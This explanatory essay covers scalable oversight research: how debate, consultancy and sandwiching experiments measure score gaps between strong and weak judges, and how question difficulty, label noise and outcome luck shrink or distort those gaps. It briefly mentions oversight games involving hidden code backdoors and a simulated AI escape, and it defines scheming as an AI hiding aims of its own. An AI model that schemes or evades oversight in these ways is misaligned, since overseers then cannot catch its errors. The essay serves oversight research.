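# Which oversight questions separate strong judges from weak ones

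## What a gap between judges is and why oversight research needs one

An oversight question asks a judge, human or AI, to decide whether an answer, a plan or a prediction is right. Researchers who study the supervision of advanced AI put such questions to judges of differing ability, and the difference they find between judges depends a good deal on the question. For example, a judge can mark a mathematical proof written in ordinary language as pass or fail, or rank it against other proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares expensive frontier models with much cheaper ones on both tasks. On pass or fail, all but one of the cheaper judges were statistically level with the best judge, at a tenth to a hundredth of the frontier models' cost. The cheaper judges did worse at ranking. Their rank correlations with the human scores were 0.62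 to 0.68, compared with 0.715 for Opus and 0.704 for Gemini, the two frontier judges, where 1 would mean an identical order.

So a developer would consider the cheap judges good enough based on pass or fail alone, but not good enough based on the ranking alone.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. It arises from the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs like those rated highly. If the raters can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones, training rewards the bad outputs they approve. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that false approvals do more damage than false rejections, because a false approval teaches the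 model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the aim as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

Many experiments use one of two procedures. One is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue before a judge, usually for opposing answers, and the judge decides which model is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who would miss an error alone will recognise it once an opponent points it out.

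In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question the model. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate, and experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

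### Scores and the two gaps

Researchers score judges against an answer key. For a computer program, the key can come from running tests; for a forecast, from later events; and for an exam, from the people who set it. Some questions have no dependable key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether a future AI system is scheming (hiding aims of its own). Human experts may disagree on such judgements.

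The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions a judge gets right, but it ignores confidence. The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability the judge states and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an answer is correct, and one judge gives it a 90% chance of being correct while another gives it 60%. Both count as right, so they tie on accuracy, but their Brier scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

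Any score should also be compared with the base rate, the share of answers in the question set that are correct. If 80% of the answers are correct, a judge who approves all of them without reading them is 80% accurate.

The judge gap is the difference in score between a strong judge and a weak judge on the same questions. "Strong" means having more relevant knowledge or skill, and the evidence for it has to come from outside the test, because choosing the strong judge by test score would make the argument circular. If twenty equally able people took a hard quiz and the top scorer were called the expert, luck alone would produce a gap.

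The judge gap is often confused with the judge-model gap, which is the difference in ability between a judge and the model it judges. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge-model gap by having each debater and each judge solve the tasks alone. On programming problems, the debater Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% and its judge, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%. The gap was much larger on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Because each debater faced only one judge, the experiment's five pairings give five judge-model gaps but no judge gap.

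A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two quantities can drift. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game and borrow the Elo ratings of chess. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

If the overseen system is rated 1200 and two overseers are rated 1000 and 800, the judge-model gaps are 200 and 400 rating points. The overseers succeed 24% and 9% of the time, so the judge gap is 15 percentage points. If the overseen system's rating rises to 2000, both judge-model gaps grow by 800 points and both overseers fail more than 99% of the time. The judge gap is then less than 1 percentage point, even though the stronger overseer is still rated 200 points above the weaker one.

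Experiments tend not to separate the two gaps, because switching to a weaker judge while keeping the same debaters changes both. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, tests a procedure in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing against each other. With the consultants held fixed, the procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge and trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. The paper recommends the procedure for settings where the judge is much weaker than the consultants. That may be right, but the results would fit equally well if weak judges simply found collaborative transcripts easier to follow, whatever the level of the consultants. An experiment that kept the same judge and changed the consultants could distinguish between these explanations.

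### Sandwiching

Testing an oversight method requires someone who knows the right answers and overseers who don't. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing a task at which a model does better than one group of people and worse than another, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability falls between those of the two groups. Cotra's examples include people who cannot code supervising a coding model, and people who barely know French supervising a model that translates between French and English. The experts take no part in the supervision, and their judgements are used only at the end, to assess the results.

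Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early, simplified version in 2022. They hired ten people to answer multiple-choice questions from one of two sets. MMLU consists largely of questions from school, university and professional exams. QuALITY consists of questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes to consult a story, which was too little time to read it through. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model that made frequent mistakes, and another 100 without it.

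| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The judge gap between experts and unaided participants was therefore about 33 points on MMLU and 45 on QuALITY. Talking to an unreliable assistant closed a little over half of the gap on both benchmarks, and participants with the assistant also scored higher than the model alone. These results were encouraging in 2022, but on MMLU the participants' average stated confidence rose by 26 points with the model's help, while their accuracy rose by only 18.

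No experts took part in the study. The MMLU figure was the test makers' guess at what a committee of experts would score, and the QuALITY figure came from readers without a time limit, whose advantage was time more than skill. Bowman and colleagues also left out two of the ten non-expert participants, one for each question set, who had scored 84% and 89% unaided and had outdone the model. Their reason was sound, since a person who already knows more than the model does not belong in the non-expert group, but the size of the gap depends partly on that choice. Including the two would raise the unaided averages to about 63% and 57% and narrow the judge gap on each set by five to eight points, though most of the gap would remain.

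The participants also saw the right answer after every question. Nobody supervising a model on open questions would have that help, and Bowman and colleagues listed this among their reservations.

### What a tie can mean

If experts and non-experts had both scored 90% on MMLU, there would have been no gap for an assistant to close, and one that supplied real expertise would have produced the same results as one that supplied none. Such a question set can still expose a harmful method, because accuracy would drop, but it cannot show that a method makes up for missing knowledge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* had this problem with a second pair of consultants, where judge ability did not vary significantly, and so left that pair out of its comparison of judges.

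A tie at the bottom of the scale is slightly different, because a method might improve two judges who were both guessing if the answer key comes from test runs or later events. That improvement would be evidence that the method adds information, but it would be little evidence about whether a non-expert using the method can replace an expert.

Weak and strong judges often tie in practice. A tie may mean that the weak judge is good enough for the task, so paying for a stronger one would be a waste. It may also mean that the judges differ in important ways that the test questions don't detect. A developer who mistakes the second case for the first will train a model on labels full of unnoticed errors.

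In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) report a tie that looks much more like a shared inability to tell good work from bad. Their judges graded plans in which a model calls a series of software tools to carry out a request, and a rule-based scorer supplied the key. On hard requests, with no reference solution to consult, six judges ranging from a small open model to frontier systems all had roughly 77% to 82% agreement with the key. The judges' instructions were to give full marks by default. The benchmark calculates agreement by subtracting the distance between the judge's mark and the key's mark from 1, so a judge that gave every plan full marks would get a score equal to the plans' average mark in the key. A result near 80% may therefore reflect the quality of the plans more than the ability of the judges.

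Verma and colleagues checked this by changing the default to half marks. Agreement rose by at most one point on plans from the three strongest planning models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points on plans from the two weakest. They conclude that task difficulty causes most of the ceiling, at least for capable planners. On either explanation, the tie is weak evidence that the small judge is good, because the large judges missed the same errors. The benchmark could still identify a bad judge, even though it could not rank the decent ones. A seventh judge, an older model called Prometheus-2 that was built specifically for grading, scored only about 60%.

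The tie on mathematical proofs is harder to interpret. The cheap judges' lower rank correlations mean that they picked up less of what the human graders saw. A pass mark may hide that loss, but the loss could still matter. Sample size matters too. With 200 questions and two judges who are each right 80% of the time, chance alone can produce a difference of about eight points in either direction if their errors are unrelated. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* concludes only that the best cheap judges are not measurably worse.

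A weak judge that ties with a strong one should therefore be called adequate only if two conditions hold. Its accuracy should be high and well above what it would get by always giving the same answer, and a worse judge should have scored lower on the same questions.

### When the strong judge is a model

The strong judge was nominally a human expert in 2021 and 2022, but by late 2026 it is often a model. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that few people follow, such as the 3D printing of organs. Before any debate, human non-experts picked the true statement 48% of the time, no better than chance, while language models given no special instructions about what to believe picked it 80% of the time.

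Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design. Carro and colleagues balanced their human sample so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, which keeps human accuracy near 50%. No specialist checked the statements, either. Even so, the human participants are clearly the weak judges.

Researchers need to establish which judge is stronger separately for each task. Studies often compare a model's verdicts with the pooled labels of several human raters, and models often seem to match or surpass people on that measure. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examines three benchmarks, this time giving the human raters a matched baseline, and finds humans ahead overall on all three.

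Researchers also use models as both the overseer and the system being overseen, because models are quick and cheap to test. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, a weak model stands in for humans and a strong model stands in for the systems that humans may someday have to oversee. The strong model trains on the weak model's labels, and the score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between weak and strong performance that the strong model closes.

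Cotra had already asked what would happen once a model outdid every human at a task, leaving no experts more capable than the model. Cotra's working assumption was that methods which had helped weaker humans match stronger ones would probably keep working. Sandwiching cannot test that assumption directly, because it only supplies evidence from tasks where a stronger judge still exists, and only if the questions let that judge do better than a weaker one. Whether they do depends on their difficulty, noise in the outcome and in the answer key, how finely the outcome distinguishes between answers, base rates, whether there are cues a judge can learn, information hidden from the judge, and whether a model has trained against the judge.

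## Question difficulty: no gap when questions are too easy or too hard

Two judges of very different ability will tie on a question that both find trivial, and they will tie again on a question that neither can answer. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that test designers use to analyse exams, expresses this in a formula. In its two-parameter model, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

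P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Analysts usually set average ability to 0 and the standard deviation of ability to 1, so a judge at θ = 1 is better than about 84% of people.

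Suppose the strong judge is at θ = 1 and the weak judge is at θ = −1. On a question with a = 1 and b = 0, the strong judge is right 73% of the time and the weak judge 27%, a gap of 46 points. If b rises to 4, both judges nearly always fail (5% and 1%) and the gap falls to 4 points. It is also 4 points at b = −4, where both nearly always succeed (99% and 95%). Raising a to 2 widens the gap at b = 0 to 76 points, but narrows it at the other difficulties:

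| Difficulty b | Judge gap if a = 1 | Judge gap if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 points | under 1 point |
| −2 | 22 points | 12 points |
| 0 | 46 points | 76 points |
| 2 | 22 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 4 points | under 1 point |

A highly discriminating question separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it, but it barely separates two people who are both well above or both well below that level. So when questions are too easy or too hard for both judges, a highly discriminating set can separate them less well than a less discriminating one.

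The formula lets a weak judge's chance of success fall to zero, which suits questions with open answers. On a true-or-false question, a judge who knows nothing is still right about half the time. Test designers account for this by adding a floor to the curve. With a floor of 50%, the largest gap in the a = 1 column shrinks from 46 points to 23. On many oversight questions, the judge decides only whether an answer is right or wrong, so the gap can be only half as large.

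### Which forecasting questions identify good forecasters

Because forecasters state probabilities instead of picking answers, *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) adapts the exam formula to the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which thousands of people forecast geopolitical events. The paper rounds each forecast to one of six probabilities between 0 and 1 and models the chance that a forecaster of given ability would earn each of the resulting Brier scores. If right and wrong were the only possible scores, its formula would reduce to the two-parameter model, apart from a constant shift in difficulty.

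Their main sample had 241 very active forecasters and 157 yes-or-no events. Discrimination ranged from 0.04 to 10.43, with a mean of 2.29. Events with high average Brier scores, meaning forecasters got them badly wrong overall, tended to discriminate poorly. The model fitted 22 events badly, and their mean discrimination was only 0.3. Thirteen of those 22 ended in a change from the status quo, compared with 19 of the other 135. Bo and colleagues describe some events with high Brier scores as inherently unpredictable. When a surprise happens, a careful forecaster who predicted no change gets a bad score along with everyone else.

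The analysis provides limited evidence about hard questions because most of its events were fairly easy, with only 15 of the 157 having a difficulty above 0. The model also restricts discrimination to positive values. If better forecasters did worse than poor ones on an event, the model would give that event a discrimination close to zero, and the two groups would appear to have tied.

A forecaster's estimated ability in this model depends on a weighted sum of Brier scores, in which events that discriminate well count for more. This weighting separated the project's "superforecasters" from the other participants by 2.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 for the plain Brier score. That comparison is partly circular, because the project had chosen the superforecasters by their Brier scores over the same years. The 130 forecasters who continued into a fourth year provide a better test.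 Ability estimates from the first three years accounted for 39% of the variation in their fourth-year Brier scores, and plain Brier scores from the same period accounted for 37%. Knowing which questions discriminate therefore helped only slightly, probably because each person had forecast well over a hundred events and the uninformative ones had mostly averaged out. They would average out less for a judge who answers only twenty questions.

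The same question can also change in difficulty. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2016), in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, built a model for comparing people who forecast different events at different times, and Bo and colleagues took their sample of 241 forecasters from this earlier work. In the version that Bo and colleagues set out, a forecast depends on the question's easiness, the forecaster's ability and an error term:

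y = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)exp(−b₂t) + λθ + error.

Here y is the forecast after the probit transformation, which maps probabilities onto the whole number line, and t is the number of days until the outcome is known. The question's easiness changes from b₀, long before the outcome, to b₁ on the day of the outcome, at a rate set by b₂. The parameter λ serves as the discrimination parameter.

With λ = 0.5 and easiness at 0, the same two judges, at θ = 1 and θ = −1, give the true outcome probabilities of 69% and 31%. Once news has raised easiness to 2, they give it 99% and 93%, and the gap has fallen from 38 points to 6. So a forecasting question may identify good forecasters in March but be useless for this by June. Bo and colleagues note exceptions, such as a sudden event just before the deadline that surprises everyone.

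### Plateaus in oversight skill

The Elo formula that Engels and colleagues use for oversight is the two-parameter model in different units. The overseen system's rating replaces difficulty, and discrimination is fixed at ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058 per rating point, for every opponent. An overseer facing a far stronger system is like a student facing a question at b = 4.

Engels and colleagues add a second curve, which relates an overseer's rating at a particular oversight game to its general ability, g:

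- if g is at or below a threshold g₁, the rating stays at its minimum, E₁;
- between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂, the rating is E₁ + α(g − g₁), a straight line with slope α;
- if g is at or above g₂, the rating stays at its maximum, E₂.

The lower plateau represents players who don't understand the game at all, such as toddlers at chess. The upper plateau represents games that a player can master completely, such as noughts and crosses. Two judges on the same plateau have the same oversight rating, so the gap between them is zero however much their general abilities differ. On the item response curve, by contrast, the gap shrinks towards the extremes but never reaches zero.

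The evidence for the full curve comes from a toy game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. The curve had both plateaus and a rise between them, though some of the weaker models did not fit it well. Engels and colleagues suggest that Arena ratings may partly reflect what people like rather than intelligence.

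They then looked at four games closer to real oversight, which involved social deduction, debate, hidden backdoors in code and a simulated AI escape. For each game they compared a straight line with three versions that had a plateau at the bottom, at the top or at both ends. They chose among these four curves with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The criterion can identify the best of the four, but even that curve may fit poorly.

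In these games, the overseers' ratings mostly rose in a straight line or stayed nearly flat. For example, debate judges improved with general ability on three question sets but hardly at all on a fourth, BoolQ. Each set had only 20 questions. The clear evidence for two plateaus therefore comes from the counting game. The 14 models may have been too similar to reach the plateaus in the other games, as their Arena ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377. When Engels and colleagues projected success rates for the four games, they assumed ratings would never level off.

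### Experts, novices and problem structure

Research on human experts had proposed a similar pattern almost three decades earlier. In *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments*, Spence and Brucks (1997) tried to explain why so many studies had found experts little better than novices. They pointed to the problem's initial structure, which is roughly how fully the problem has already been defined when the person receives it. They predicted that the difference between experts and novices would be largest at moderate levels of structure and smallest at both extremes.

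If a form lists every relevant fact about a house and explains how to combine them into a price, a novice can fill it in about as well as a professional. Professional knowledge also helps little if nobody knows which facts matter. Experts should have the largest advantage between these extremes, where the important facts can be identified but the judge has to pick them out.

Spence and Brucks tested this by changing features of a task to make it more or less structured. Expertise helped less when the problem had more structure, and experts were more confident in their decisions than novices. This supports the prediction for more structured problems, but the claim that expertise also stops helping when a problem has almost no structure needs separate evidence.

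Whether experts outperform novices also depends on the kind of answer they have to give. Spence (1996), in *Problem-problem solver characteristics affecting the calibration of judgments*, asked experts and novices for both a best estimate and a range around it. The experts' best estimates were more accurate, but their ranges were narrower and contained the actual outcome less often than the novices' ranges.

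### Finding datasets that separate judges

Estimating discrimination properly takes many judges and many answers. A team preparing an oversight experiment usually has only a handful of models, so it is more practical to use the cruder method of running them all on several datasets and seeing where their scores spread out.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for sandwiching and other oversight experiments. They contain long solutions or arguments, some sound and some flawed, with expert descriptions of the flaws. Three cover medicine, programming and graduate-level science, and a fourth consists mostly of mathematical problems. The fifth, CELS, contains model-written arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language that few people speak.

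Recchia and colleagues deliberately included hard questions. They filled the medical dataset with exam questions, 80% of which a version of GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, and half of the programming dataset with faulty programs whose bugs GPT-4 had missed. Selecting questions this way removes those that are too easy, but it also makes the model used for selection look weaker than it is, since some of its failures will have been bad luck. It may make related models look weaker too.

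Recchia and colleagues asked five models to decide whether a solution was correct or flawed, and to identify the error in a flawed one. For the second task, a Claude model checked whether the answer matched the expert's description of the error. The scores below are for Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's o3-mini, and the human experts used as a baseline.

| Dataset and task | Llama 3.3 70B | o3-mini | Human experts |
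|---|---|---|---|
| Programs: correct or flawed? | 67.6% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Surgery: is each sentence correct? | 80.1% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| Lojban: is each sentence correct? | 68.0% | 81.4% | 92.3% |
| Lojban: what is the error? | 35.0% | 71.5% | 86.7% |
| Medicine: what is the error? | 5.0% | 66.2% | 34.4% |
| Faulty arguments with the right verdict on a program: what is the error? | 6.7% | 23.6% | 26.4% |

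The programming questions were too easy to separate o3-mini from the experts, but they separated Llama from o3-mini by 30 points. The Lojban questions separated all three, and Lojban was the only subject on which every model scored clearly below the human baseline. The questions in the last row were nearly too hard to separate judges, since even the experts found the error barely a quarter of the time. But the programmers often disagreed about what was wrong with those arguments, so some of the low scores may be due to a poor answer key rather than hard questions.

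On the medical questions, o3-mini matched the recorded errors almost twice as often as the baseline clinicians, who each worked alone. The answer key also has problems here, because the two clinicians who reviewed each question chose the same answer only about half the time.

Asking models to identify the error often separated those that looked similar when they gave only a verdict. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had verdict accuracies of 70.4% and 75.1%, a difference of about 5 points. When they had to identify the first error in a flawed solution, they scored 41.0% and 65.4%, a difference of 24 points. GPT-4o rejected three-quarters of the flawed solutions, so it must often have reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason, which lowered its score only when it had to identify the error.

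These scores also come from models from 2024 and early 2025. Difficulty matters only relative to the judges, and judges have improved a great deal since then. Anyone who wants to use the Lojban questions now would have to check that they are still hard for current models.

### Splitting a judgment into simple criteria

If a whole judgment is too hard for a small judge, a developer might break it into smaller ones. For example, the developer could ask whether a proof states the theorem and whether it covers the case n = 0, instead of asking whether the proof is good. In the two-parameter model, this would lower the difficulty b until weak and strong judges were both on the flat top of the curve, so a small judge would be enough.

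Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, compared small and large judges on criteria of this kind. Most of the team works for PortexAI, which has an evaluation platform, and the benchmark is proprietary, so the results are hard for outsiders to check. The benchmark has 75 tasks, mostly in science and mathematics, with criteria written by experts. Four frontier models attempted the tasks, and two juries of five open-weight models then voted pass or fail on each criterion that required judgement. The models in one jury had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters each, and those in the other were much larger.

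The two juries reached the same decision on about 84% of criteria. Their scores for whole tasks correlated at 0.88, and they gave identical scores on at least 70% of tasks. The small jury cost about 95% less, so it may be good value for someone who only wants a rough idea of how well a model is doing.

The votes within each jury, however, suggest that breaking the evaluation into criteria did not make it easy for every judge. The small judges split three to two on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the large ones. If the small judges had found the criteria easy, they should nearly always have agreed. One criterion required an answer to argue that a mathematical object satisfied a defining equation, but the answer only restated the general definition. All five large judges failed it, while two of the small ones gave it credit, one of them reasoning that the displayed formula was exactly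 what the definition required. The criterion was short and explicit, but applying it still took some understanding of the mathematics.

Agreement of 84% is also less impressive where most answers fail, because two juries that fail almost everything will agree often even without much skill. The juries agreed most often, on 90% of criteria, when grading GPT-5.4, whose answers earned an average of 15% of the available marks. They agreed least often, on 76%, when grading Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers earned 50% from the large jury and 37% from the small one.

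Voting may also explain some of the small jury's success. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 84% of the time. Real models tend to share errors, so the true benefit is probably smaller, but it would exist even without splitting the judgment into criteria.

Looram and colleagues conclude that small juries cannot replace large ones where individual criteria matter. However, they had no expert grades to show which jury was right when a small and a large one disagreed. They also did not ask the same juries for a single overall verdict, so we can't tell whether grading by individual criteria narrowed the gap. Testing that would require the juries to grade the same answers both ways, with expert grades as the reference.

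## Noise in outcomes and in answer keys

Expert grades could show which of two juries was right only if the grades themselves were right. Mistakes in an answer key are called label noise. The key to a forecasting question can be perfectly accurate, since it records what happened, but there can still be outcome noise, where an unlikely event makes a good forecast look bad. Both kinds of noise usually make the gap between strong and weak judges harder to see, and some mistakes in a key can create a gap or reverse one.

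### Random errors in the key

Suppose the answers in a question set are either right or wrong, and careless data entry flips a share η (eta) of the labels at random. A judge with true accuracy a now scores a point by being right where the label is right, or by being wrong where the label is wrong too. The judge's measured accuracy is

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a.

The answer key's error rate, η, is the same for both judges, so the gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − 2η. If a strong judge is right 90% of the time, a weak judge is right 75% of the time, and η is 0.2, they score 74% and 65%, and the gap falls from 15 points to 9. At η = 0.5, the key is no better than chance and the gap disappears.

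*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives the general factor for c possible answers, 1 − cη/(c − 1). With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, η = 0.2 would leave 11 of the 15 points.

A smaller gap takes many more questions to detect. Researchers often plan for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each judge answers a separate set of questions, the number needed per judge is about

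n = 7.85 × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²,

where a₁ and a₂ are the measured accuracies and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. That comes to 97 questions per judge with a perfect key and 407 with the noisy one.

Giving both judges the same questions usually reduces the number. The standard test for this design is McNemar's test, which, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains, uses the questions on which one judge is right and the other wrong. Questions that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong no longer add noise to the comparison. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the required sample size, which for right-or-wrong answers works out as

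n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g².

Here g is the measured gap and d is the share of questions on which the judges disagree. Label noise also distorts the measured gap less in this design. When the judges give the same answer, a wrong label changes both scores equally, so the difference between them is still zero. A wrong label affects the gap only when the judges disagree, because the judge who answered incorrectly then gets the point.

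| Design | Perfect key | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 97 per judge, 194 in all | 407 per judge, 814 in all |
| Same questions, unrelated errors | 97 | 283 |
| Same questions, overlapping errors | 73 | 216 |

In the last row, both judges are wrong on the same 6% of questions, so they disagree on 23%. They would disagree on 30% if their errors were unrelated, and on 35% if they never failed on the same question. In that last case, a perfect key would require 115 shared questions.

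Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so comparing two models takes fewer questions when both answer the same set. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that this design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the standard formula for separate sets. Even so, neighbours on a leaderboard are often too close to separate. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has 12,032 questions, but four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten fell short of the 80% power standard. The count rose to six when Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

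How noisy an answer key is depends partly on what it records. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) used two separate labelling procedures to check AI-written solutions. They agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of solutions, but on whether the reasoning contained an error for only 79.3%. If the procedures make independent random errors at the same rate, these figures imply error rates of about 2% for final answers and 12% for reasoning. The measured gap between strong and weak judges would then shrink by about 4% for final answers and 23% for reasoning. A noisier key therefore reduces the advantage that asking for the error had over asking for a verdict in *FindTheFlaws*.

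Random errors tend not to change the order of the judges. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, randomly flipped labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreement. The model rankings had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with the original rankings. The paper adds that these results do not rule out systematic bias.

### Errors that favour one judge

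Suppose an answer key is wrong on 10 questions out of 100, each time because the person who wrote it chose a tempting wrong answer. A weak judge chooses the same wrong answer on all ten, while a strong judge answers them correctly. If the strong judge is right on 90 of the 100 questions and the weak judge on 75, the strong judge scores 80 against this key and the weak judge scores 85. If the ten errors had been random, the strong judge would have scored about 12 points higher than the weak one.

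Toner and Storkey prove that only one kind of label noise guarantees that the model with the best score on the faulty labels is also the best on the true ones. The errors must be equally likely on every question, be spread evenly over the wrong answers, and leave the true answer as the most common label. In one experiment with 42% of labels corrupted unevenly, the decision tree (a simple kind of classifier) that scored highest on the faulty labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best available. Their neural networks were much less sensitive. Using faulty labels to decide when to stop training them worked about as well as using clean ones in 93% of the settings they tried.

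Errors in real answer keys are often far from random. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 MMLU questions to an earlier check of the benchmark, which had flagged 374 of them (6.25%) as having label errors. On the difficulty scale of item response theory, the flagged questions averaged +1.86 and the others −0.10. A wrong key makes a question look hard because it marks able models wrong along with the rest.

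This is a problem for anyone who builds a hard question set by collecting questions that models get wrong, as Recchia and colleagues did for medicine. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines image benchmarks made this way. On part of one of them, ImageNet-Hard, accepting corrected labels alongside the original ones raised the accuracy of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors were on images with no correct answer in the original key. The paper suggests that strong models may lose most from labeling errors, since faulty questions can make up a larger share of their remaining errors. Correcting the labels changed the models' rankings only modestly (rank correlation 0.90).

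Errors by an automated grader can have a larger effect. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 cases from six benchmarks, most of them questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. The model was at fault in only 19 cases. In 194 the question or its reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

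On PHYBench, one of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro had led GPT-5.6-Sol by 46.5% to 26.5%. After the corrections they scored 89.9% and 90.2%, so the 20-point gap had come almost entirely from flaws in the benchmark. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the corrections widened GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B from 23 points to 40. Removing flawed questions could explain all of that growth. The set shrank from 202 questions to 116, and if neither model had scored on any of the removed questions, their removal alone would have raised the lead to 40 points.

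These comparisons may be biased in GPT-5.6-Sol's favor. On four of the benchmarks, including these two, the physicists checked only questions that it had failed, so flawed questions that only the other models had failed stayed in.

A judge can also score well because it has learned the answer key's mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of models' answers to find suspicious labels. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. One frontier reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. According to the paper, this is consistent with the model having seen the benchmark in training or having been tuned too closely to it.

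Developers sometimes use the majority verdict of several strong AI judges as the answer key instead of human labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that frontier judges share many of their errors. On RewardBench, a set of paired responses, the correlation between the errors of frontier judges from different companies averaged 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Gemini models. Between frontier and open-weight judges it was 0.07. By the usual formula, six judges with an average correlation of 0.44 provide about as much evidence as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44) = 1.9 independent ones. A key made from their verdicts would tend to mark another frontier judge correct when it made the same mistakes, and so exaggerate its lead over an open-weight judge.

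### Chance in outcomes

If an event has true probability p and a judge gives it probability q, the judge's expected Brier score is p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q², which can be rewritten as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The judge's error is (q − p)². The remainder, p(1 − p), is outcome noise, which even a judge who knew the true probability could not avoid. It is the same for everyone who forecasts the question, so it cancels in the difference between two judges' expected scores.

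Luck does not cancel out when two judges' scores on the same question are compared. If an event has a probability of 0.6, a strong judge who says 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and a weak judge who says 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25 (lower is better). The strong judge's actual score is better by 0.09 if the event happens and worse by 0.11 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.098, nearly ten times the expected difference of 0.01. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 750 independent questions of this kind.

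When the strong judge knows the true probability, the number needed is roughly

n = 31.4 × p(1 − p) / (q − p)²,

where q is the weak judge's forecast. A larger error by the weak judge makes the difference much easier to detect. If the weak judge says 0.4 in the same example, 188 questions are enough. More predictable events help too. With p = 0.95 and a weak forecast of 0.85, the error is still 10 points but the number falls to about 150.

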